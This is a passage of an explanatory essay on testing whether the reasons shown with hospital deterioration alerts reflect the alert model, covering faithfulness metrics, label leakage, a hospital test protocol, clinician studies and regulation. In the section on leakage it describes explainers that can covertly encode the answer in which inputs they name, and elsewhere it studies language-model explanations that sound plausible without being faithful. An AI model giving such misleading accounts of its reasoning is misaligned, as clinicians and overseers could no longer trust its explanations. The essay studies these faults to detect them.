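Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a score for language models' explanations of themselves. A model answers a question about a case, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer, which is another language model, sees the case and the answer and predicts how the first model will answer for a similar case. The observer makes one prediction with the explanation and one without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

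normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. A negative score means the explanations made the observers' predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, three of which covered heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. Explanations improved accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% when normalised. The normalised gain varied widely by task, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

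For the ten models with published figures, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In the breast cancer data, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to do this when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiotherapy. Mayne and colleagues note that their score is an average, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the explanation of any one case is safe to rely on.

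### What changes when another model explains

In one part of the study, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This closely resembles decoupling, in which one model makes the decision and another explains it without access to how the first model reached it.

Models' own explanations did better than those borrowed from other models in all five families tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Normalised gains were 30.2% to 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with borrowed ones. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the difference is small, since the borrowed explanations kept 88% to 95% of the benefit.

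This result may mean that an explanation from a separate model is nearly as good as one from the model being explained. More worryingly, most of the benefit may come from general reasoning about the task, which any competent model can supply, so that the test barely distinguishes a faithful explanation from a plausible one. Both are probably true to some extent for language models, which learn from similar text and may well judge a heart patient in similar ways. I would not expect the result to carry over to a tree-based alert model that relies on test orders, because it has much less in common with a language model.

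A hospital that runs a prediction test on a system with separate alert and explanation models should therefore include a control. For each alert, the observer also gets an explanation from a model that has seen only the patient's record and the fact that an alert was raised. If the hospital's explanations don't help the observer predict the alert model's behavior any better than the control explanations do, they contain no detectable information about the alert model beyond medical common sense.

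The test also works only if some altered patients have lost one input but kept another that usually occurs with it. For the woman with the raised lactate, one copy of her record could omit the lactate rise and another could omit the four orders. A reader who believes "lactate rose" will expect only the second copy to trigger an alert, but only the first one does. The reader is wrong about both copies, so if observers without an explanation are right half the time, the normalised gain is (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or −1. If every altered patient had lost both the orders and the lactate rise, the same explanation would have seemed perfect.

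### Hazard: patients who could not exist

Deletion and prediction tests both depend on changed records, and a careless change can produce a patient unlike any in the alert model's training data. For example, a lactate of zero is impossible, and even a normal lactate may be impossible in someone whose other results all show severe shock. The alert model will still return a score, but that score may reveal little about how the model handles real patients.

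In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for faithfulness. *Agreement* (used here in a different sense from the one above) means that the explanation correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes an input. *Validity* means that the model's training prepared it for the changed inputs. Their company, Guide Labs, trains language models on text with randomly hidden words, which prepares them for inputs with missing words. They have a commercial interest in concluding that other models are hard to explain, but the concern about unfamiliar inputs is widely accepted.

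Many clinical alert models already handle missing values, because most patients lack most tests. However, marking a lactate result as missing also removes the record that a doctor was worried enough to order the test, and that loss alone can lower the score. The team should test the effect of the value by keeping the order and substituting an earlier result, and test the effect of the order by removing both.

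Another proposed remedy is to remove the inputs from all the records and train a new model on what is left, so that records with those gaps match its training data. But the result describes the new model, so it doesn't help explain an alert that the old one raised.

Using real patients almost entirely avoids the problem of unrealistic test cases. Mayne and colleagues paired each case with an actual record that differed in at most two characteristics. They report that Matton and colleagues' approach, in which a language model rewrites one concept at a time, produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to the breast cancer data. But the match a tester most needs, such as a patient with new orders and no change in lactate, may be rare in real records. A practical compromise is to change related inputs together, try several realistic replacement values, and report how much the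 result depends on the values chosen.

### Hazard: explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can also score well by selecting evidence for a conclusion the explainer already knows. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath call this *label leakage* in *Don't be fooled* (2023). In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the discharge summary includes "denies chest pain". If the explanation highlights "chest pain" but leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

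Jethani and colleagues measure explanations with an *inclusion curve*. They keep only the most important n% of inputs, predict the outcome from those, and repeat this for different values of n. The overall score is:

inclusion score = average over n and patients of log p(correct outcome | top n% of inputs)

Scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better. A separate model makes the predictions. It is trained on records with randomly hidden inputs, so that records with missing inputs resemble its training data.

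Jethani and colleagues prove that a subset of the inputs can predict better on average than all of them, which shouldn't normally happen, if the attribution method is given the true outcome. The method can give low ranks to every input that points the other way, so the remaining inputs make the right answer look more certain than the full record does. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, which the paper calls *class-dependent*, can all do this because they explain one chosen outcome at a time. If the method uses the model's predicted outcome instead, the subset can't predict better on average than the full record, but it can still make the prediction look too certain for some patients.

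They tested ten methods on heart tracings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive care database used in Google's study. On all three datasets, many of the class-dependent methods scored higher with a few inputs than with all the inputs when they were given the true outcome. Two alternative methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which try to preserve the predicted probability of every outcome, mostly did not.

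The results were less clear when the methods received the predicted outcome, as they would in practice. On MIMIC-IV, where the task was to predict readmission within 30 days, the class-dependent methods did slightly better on average:

| Method | Type | Inclusion score on MIMIC-IV (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Class-dependent | −0.614 (−0.620 to −0.609) |
| SHAP | Class-dependent | −0.615 (−0.621 to −0.608) |
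| SHAP-KL | Preserves all probabilities | −0.618 (−0.623 to −0.613) |
| FastSHAP-KL | Preserves all probabilities | −0.634 (−0.638 to −0.631) |
| Integrated gradients | Class-dependent | −0.635 (−0.638 to −0.632) |

The differences are tiny. A score of −0.614 corresponds to a typical probability of 54.1% for the correct outcome, and −0.618 to 53.9%. The alternative methods did better on average on the other two datasets. Jethani and colleagues conclude that neither type is clearly better when the methods use predicted outcomes. Their theoretical point still holds, but it is not a strong reason for a hospital to replace SHAP.

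Leakage is a particular concern for alerts because software usually shows reasons only after an alert has fired. The explainer can therefore treat every case as an alert and pick out worrying findings. Suppose low blood pressure and a high lactate raise a patient's risk from 0.12 to 0.33, and good urine output lowers it to 0.25. An explanation that names only the blood pressure and lactate has a comprehensiveness of 0.21, which looks excellent. But keeping only those two inputs gives a risk of 0.33, so the sufficiency gap is −0.08. A negative gap means the explanation makes the patient look riskier than the alert model's own estimate. Evaluators should report it as a fault rather than round it up to zero or count it as a success.

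In a more extreme version, the explainer encodes the answer in *which* inputs it selects, whatever their values. Jethani and colleagues cite their earlier finding that some trained explainers can do this. For example, an explainer could show potassium for every patient who will get an alert and sodium for every other patient. An observer trained on these explanations would learn the code and predict every alert correctly, even though neither measurement had affected the alert model.

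Mayne and colleagues' prediction test offers some protection against explanations that carry the answer in code. Observers have to predict the answer to a different case. They receive the original answer whether or not they see the explanation, so repeating it in code gives them no new information. The observers also had no training on the explanations, from which they could have learned a code.

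Madsen and colleagues describe a related fault in which a label covers only part of the information in a variable. A deletion test could correctly show that removing a lactate result stops the alert, but the word "lactate" on the screen would still not show that the order for the test contributed to the alert.

### A protocol for a hospital

A hospital can run some of these tests with little help from the alert model's supplier, but the most useful ones require *query access*, the ability to submit changed records and receive new scores. The supplier can provide this without revealing the model's code or weights.

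| Step | What to do | Access to the alert model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the inputs | List everything the explanation can mention, and mark anything the alert model never receives | A list of its inputs |
| 2. Collect alerts | Save a few hundred consecutive alerts, true and false, with the record, both models' outputs and the time of the previous alert | Logged scores and the alert rule |
| 3. Measure agreement | Calculate it separately for true alarms, false alarms and patients without alerts | Logged scores |
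| 4. Run deletion tests | Reset the named inputs, then everything else, and apply the real alert rule each time | Query access |
| 5. Compare attributions | Calculate similarity, and look for influential inputs that the explanations omit | Query access for SHAP; internal gradients for integrated gradients |
| 6. Run a prediction test | Ask clinicians to predict alerts for altered patients, with the explanation, without it and with a borrowed one | Query access, or logged scores for pairs of similar real patients |
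| 7. Repeat | Rerun steps 1 to 6 after any change to either model, the rule or ordering practices | As above |

Checking the alert model's list of inputs comes first because it takes little work and can settle whether an explanation is faithful, as it does for the phrases in pCART Explainer. Anything in the explanation that the alert model never received needs a different label on the screen, regardless of later test results.

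The alerts in step 2 should be consecutive so that nobody can choose the convincing ones. With 200 alerts, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a serious problem but not to compare two good explainers. The team should also decide before the test what result would be unacceptable. They might require that resetting the named inputs stops at least 80% of alerts, and that resetting the same number of other inputs stops far fewer. No study has established the right thresholds, so these figures are a matter of judgment.

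For the deletion tests, the team needs a copy of the alert model that can't page anyone and is the same version that raised the alerts. Rerunning each record unchanged before deleting anything, and checking that the score matches the logged one, will reveal a wrong version or a missing input that would spoil the results.

If the supplier refuses query access, the hospital can still look for natural experiments in its logs. The Epic index recalculates every 15 minutes, so two consecutive records for a patient may differ in only one or two measurements. If the score jumps when four orders arrive and barely moves when the lactate result comes back, that is evidence that the orders affected the score more than the lactate did. This evidence is weaker than a deletion test would provide, because several inputs often change at once and the hospital can't choose which.

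Another fallback is to study a stand-in for the alert model. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) did something similar for AI agents that carry out tasks such as cancelling flights. They used small open models to trace an action back to an earlier step in the record, without querying the model that had acted. Their full system, which also used a language model to settle disagreements, found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large commercial model they tried. They say their method recovers the basis for an action in the visible record, not its cause inside the acting model. A hospital could use a stand-in this way to decide which alerts to investigate, but it would still need query access to the alert model to find out whether the alert fired for the reasons shown on the screen.

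## What should a clinician be shown with an alert?

A hospital can check whether the reasons shown with an alert match its alert model without involving clinicians. To decide what to show, it also needs to know how clinicians use the information. Clinicians like explanations, particularly fluent ones, but there is little experimental evidence that explanations help them notice when a model is wrong.

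### What clinicians ask for

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed each clinician a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will trigger the hospital's existing early warning system. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw the three main factors behind the prediction according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, Method 1 ranked first the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, and Method 2 did not list it. For the other, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

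The disagreement didn't bother the clinicians much. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would "probably always take that seriously" when an alert fired, even if the explanation was poor, because finding out what was wrong was the staff's job anyway. Three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. The clinicians wanted reasons they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure. Length of stay was less welcome as a reason, since everyone on a ward knows that long stays carry more risk.

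This supports decoupling less than it may seem. Every prediction in the exercise was correct, so ignoring the reasons did no harm. On a ward where most alerts are false, staff need the reasons mainly to decide which alerts to dismiss. Rahman and colleagues also judged the explanations against the later alarm, not against what the prediction model had used, so we don't know how the clinicians would have reacted on learning that the reasons had not come from the prediction model.

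Twelve of the 14 also linked trust to whether the tool matched their own thinking. One doctor preferred Method 2 because "it fits with my ground truth". Method 2 had missed the trigger in one of the two cases, though the paper doesn't say which case the doctor meant.

Clinicians using a live system also said they trusted it more when the colour it showed for a patient matched their own impression. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 clinicians who used the system, CONCERN, at two American hospitals. CONCERN predicts deterioration from what nurses write and how often they record vital signs, both of which change when nurses are worried about a patient. It shows a green, yellow or red circle, and clicking it opens a list of five categories, such as "vital sign frequency", with the importance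 of each.

One nurse said she could use a red score to argue for more care: "this is just evidence that we need to do intervention". But if her own notes had helped to turn the score red, she would be using her worry as evidence that the worry was justified. She could at least find this out from CONCERN's list, but not from a separate explanation model that named the patient's blood pressure.

The explanations clinicians like best can also be among those with the weakest connection to the model. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 American clinicians, most of them nurses, to compare four ways of explaining a neural network that predicts death in hospital from admission notes:

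- highlights based on the network's own attention weights
- highlights from LIME
- three similar past patients who had the predicted outcome
- reasons for and against the prediction, written by GPT-4

Fifteen clinicians preferred GPT-4's reasons and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked the attention highlights first, and 21 participants complained that the highlighted words, which included "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome.

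GPT-4 had no access to the network's workings, so its reasons were guesses. Attention weights aren't reliably faithful either, and the clinicians may have been right to dislike them. But if the network really did respond to words like "of", a hospital would want to know, and clinicians reading GPT-4's text would not have found out. Hou and Wang also screened the examples for obvious errors, so the survey shows how clinicians respond to generated reasons at their best.

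### Do explanations help clinicians resist a wrong model?

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. Most cases came with a model's predictions, and half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas behind those predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One predicted a high chance of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

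Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps, and the difference between those two losses could easily be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, cites the study as evidence that visual explanations don't remove the harm done by biased advice.

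Heat maps may have been a poor way to expose these biases, because they can show that a model used an odd part of an X-ray but not that it relied on the patient being over 80. An attribution that named age might have worked better. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that clinicians will catch a model's error if they can see its reasons.

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reported on a more recent study, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which written explanations from a language model made doctors no more accurate than a bare prediction did. According to the study's preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 photographs of skin conditions. An image model suggested diagnoses, about 79% of which were correct. Some physicians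 saw only the suggestion and the model's confidence. Others also saw highlighted areas of the photograph, similar photographs, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Since GPT-4V was explaining another model's output, this last version was a decoupled system.

The share of correct first diagnoses rose by 25.8 percentage points with the suggestion alone and by 17.7 with GPT-4V's text. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the text to 4.4 points better. So the experiment found no benefit from the text, but was too imprecise to show whether the text did harm.

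Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians resisted the image model's mistakes, because wrong suggestions hardly changed their accuracy. I'd be cautious about this, since the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without help and had little accuracy to lose. The 623 members of the public in a companion experiment had more to lose, since they only had to tell melanomas from harmless moles and were right 69.7% of the time unaided. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points when shown alone and by 21.1 points when shown with the language model's text. In one case, the image model misclassified an unusual mole as a melanoma, and the text supported the error by stating that one half of the mole didn't match the other. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, describes the effect as decreasing sharply but not completely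 with clinical training.

The one encouraging result for physicians was that their confidence tracked their accuracy better with the text than with no AI (a correlation of 0.494 against 0.084).

The timing of the suggestion also seems to matter. When physicians saw it before forming their own view, the share who were right only when the image model was right rose by 19 points with GPT-4V's text, more than with any other format. This is a crude measure of deference, because a physician who ignored the suggestions and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a three-in-four chance of getting every wrongly labelled photograph wrong, and could be counted as deferential by accident. Even so, Xu and colleagues reasonably recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's.

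It is hard to delay an alert until a doctor has assessed the patient, because the alert often brings the doctor there. A hospital can still delay part of the explanation. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed 15 nurses and doctors who use deterioration alerts at two hospitals in Brisbane. They recommend against suggesting diagnoses before someone has physically assessed the patient, partly because participants feared tunnel vision. "Breathing rate up from 16 to 28" could appear with the alert, and "possible pneumonia" only after the assessment.

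### Four designs for the same alert

It is reasonable to show an alert without reasons, as Stanford's alert text does. *To explain or not to explain* summarises the argument that clinicians can rely on a system with proven accuracy without knowing how it works, and that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to spot. But without reasons, staff lose a quick way to dismiss false alarms.

The table compares four designs for a hospital that does want to show reasons. Its example is the woman with the raised lactate, whose alert was mostly due to four new test orders.

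| Design | What the screen would show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute the alert model directly | "Four new tests ordered: +12 points. Lactate rose: +1 point." | Needs access to the alert model, and the reasons may seem unhelpful |
| Use an alert model people can read | The whole sum: 12 + 4 × 3 + 1 = 25% | Possibly less accurate alerts |
| Keep two models and withhold reasons that fail a check | Nothing, if the check is a deletion test | Many alerts without reasons |
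| Show the explanation model's output as patient context | "Also in the record: lactate rose." | Doesn't explain the alert |

### Attributing the alert model directly

Computing the reasons for an alert from the model that raised it removes the mismatch between two models. It doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because different attribution methods can produce different explanations of the same model.

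Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, studied models that predict the same kind of alarm as the tool in the Australian interviews. They explained one neural network with two methods, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), which traces the network's output back through its layers to the inputs. In the run they tabulate, both methods had the same five most important inputs across all patients. But SHAP ranked oxygen saturation first and the number of vital signs recorded fourth, while DTD ranked the number of vital signs first. Depending on the method, a hospital would conclude that the network responds mainly to patients' oxygen levels or to how often nurses take measurements.

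For individual patients, the methods used to explain the network and a boosted-tree model all gave the same top factor in 84% of cases, the same top two in 20%, and the same top three in under 3%. The 84% figure probably excludes some cases. An administrative factor such as length of stay came first in 37% of the tree model's explanations but in only 2.7% of the DTD ones, so those two could have agreed on the top factor in at most about 66% of all cases. Some of the disagreement reflects differences between the models.

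Brankovic and colleagues then checked how often the top factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm. They included only correct predictions.

| Model and method | Matches | Cases where an administrative factor came first | Matches among the other cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | 79% |
| Neural network, DTD | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |

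Length of stay can't trigger the alarm, so every explanation that put it first counted as a miss. Without those cases, the three rows are almost equal. But if the tree model relied on length of stay, an explanation that named it was faithful. This benchmark measures whether an explanation predicts what will go wrong with the patient, so a team that used it to choose an explainer could end up with one that leaves out part of what the alert model uses.

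On the wards too, the faithful reasons for an alert will sometimes be ones that clinicians find unhelpful, such as "length of stay" or "observations recorded more often". Deleting these would make the explanation misleading in the same way as Luo's clinical filter. A better compromise is to list the physiological reasons and add a line for the rest, such as "other factors, including length of stay: 40% of the rise".

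Explainers don't always disagree this much. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, three explanation techniques agreed strongly about models that predict death in intensive care. They disagreed about the minor inputs of one model that reacted only weakly to any input. The study's software also checked automatically that the explanations came from the exact models under evaluation, not slightly different copies. This would be a sensible precaution for a hospital whose supplier updates its model.

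Hospitals still need to test the explanation method on their own model. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compared six methods on intensive care data. Integrated gradients was consistently among the most faithful, while the results for many of the others varied greatly with the task and model. The SHAP variant in the study would take an estimated 300 hours to explain 137,778 predictions, or about eight seconds each. That would be impractical for every score on every patient but tolerable for the few that trigger an alert.

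### Using an alert model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that hospitals and courts should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, while any simpler explanation must be wrong about the model somewhere. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* quotes her point that an explanation model that is right 90% of the time "is wrong 10% of the time", and a reader can't tell which cases those are. Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as hospital records often do.

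The Brisbane data are a fair test of this last claim. In *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment*, Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of model to predict the early warning alarm. They compared the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise a model's alerts are at different levels of recall and is higher for better models.

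| Model | Two hours ahead | Eight hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.405 | 0.384 |
| Single decision tree | 0.592 | 0.473 |
| Boosted trees | 0.631 | 0.522 |
| Random forest | 0.636 | 0.542 |

Logistic regression did much worse than the others. The alarm goes off when a vital sign leaves its normal range, and for signs such as breathing rate, both high and low values are dangerous. Logistic regression gives each measurement a single weight, so unlike a tree, it can't represent danger at both ends. The single tree came within 0.044 of the random forest at two hours and 0.069 at eight.

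A hospital could reasonably take either side. The random forest performed better, and at eight hours the difference might mean noticeably more false alarms or missed patients, depending on the threshold. But the researchers weren't trying to build the best readable model, and a single tree can grow too large to read. Others, including Letham and colleagues, have had more success. Their stroke prediction model is as easy to follow as a conventional clinical score and matched the most accurate algorithms.

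Even a simple model is readable only if its supplier publishes it, and Epic has not published its index. A hospital that has already bought an opaque system would also have to replace it and validate the new one before gaining anything.

### Withholding reasons that fail a check

A hospital that wants to keep two models can withhold any explanation that fails a check, such as whether the explanation model would also have raised the alert. The drawbacks are that many alerts will have no reasons and that clinicians will treat a missing explanation as information about the alert.

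With the explanation model that agreed with 18 of 20 true alerts and 24 of 80 false ones, the screen would show reasons for 42 alerts, of which 43% are true. Of the 58 alerts without reasons, only two (3%) are true. Nurses would soon learn to ignore alerts without reasons, and would usually be right, but they would miss those two patients. The explanation model would in effect become part of the alert rule, though nobody had designed or tested it for that. If the team accepts this, it should combine the two models openly and evaluate the result. If not, it should at least display "no reliable explanation available" and tell staff what share of such alerts are true.

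An agreement check would also pass the wrong explanation for the woman's alert. A deletion check would catch it, but requires query access to the alert model. A hospital with that access can usually compute attributions from the alert model too, so it has little need for another model's reasons. Withholding explanations therefore makes most sense as a stopgap, for example when a supplier provides logged scores but no access to the model.

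### Showing patient context separately

The explanation model's output can be useful even if it is unrelated to the alert. Nine of Rahman and colleagues' 14 participants wanted information beyond vital signs, such as the patient's history and other illnesses. Blythe and colleagues' participants wanted their alert system to show current conditions, medications and earlier observations. A registrar said the trend matters most, because some patients' readings are always abnormal. The phrases that pCART Explainer picks out of nursing notes would fit under a heading such as "From the notes".

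Software can show much of this context without a model. For example, it can plot the last 24 hours of blood pressure straight from the record. Faithfulness isn't a concern here, because the plot doesn't explain why the alert fired. A model helps when there is too much to read, because it can select the parts worth showing.

The drawback is that context doesn't help staff judge the alert. A nurse who reads "lactate rose" under "Also in the record" still doesn't know that test orders raised the score. She may also take the context as the reason for the alert because the two appear together, and none of these interview studies or experiments tested whether a heading prevents that. Context generated by a language model is riskier than a plot. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented,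 even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

Context works best when it supplements direct attribution. The alert could show what raised the score, with the patient's recent trends under a separate heading.

### What American and European rules require

Since 2016, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must work from medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge, without analysing images or physiological signals. It must also support or make recommendations to a health professional, and let her review the basis for them independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

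The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The 2022 version recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation. Under that version, software that alerts a clinician to a life-threatening condition such as sepsis remains a device. In an emergency, the clinician may not have time to review the basis for the alert. The January 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's approach to some software that offers a single recommendation, but the agency appears to have kept its position on time-critical alerts.

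Many deterioration alerts are therefore likely to count as devices. For these, letting clinicians review the basis of a recommendation is a condition of the exemption, not a legal duty in itself. Neither the law nor the 2022 guidance specifies which model an explanation must come from. However, a supplier claiming the exemption for a decoupled system would be in a weak position, since the "basis" of a recommendation most naturally means whatever the software based it on. This is an interpretation of the wording, and the FDA has not stated it as a rule.

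The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. European device rules require such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a commercial alert based on a trained model will usually be high-risk. Alerts that only follow rules written by people, such as drug allergy warnings, generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

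Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must describe, where applicable, how the system can provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

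These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that most of the duties no longer apply directly to medical devices.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but only for uses listed in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage but not ward alerts in general. The right covers the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which is less than an account of how a model reached its score.

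The AI Act doesn't require the explanation to come from the model that raised the alert. Its duties apply to the system, and a supplier could present an alert model and an explanation model as one system. But it would be hard to argue that clinicians can interpret an alert correctly if the screen shows reasons that played no part in raising it. Labelling the explanation model's output as context would avoid that objection, but the supplier would still have to give clinicians another way to interpret the alert.
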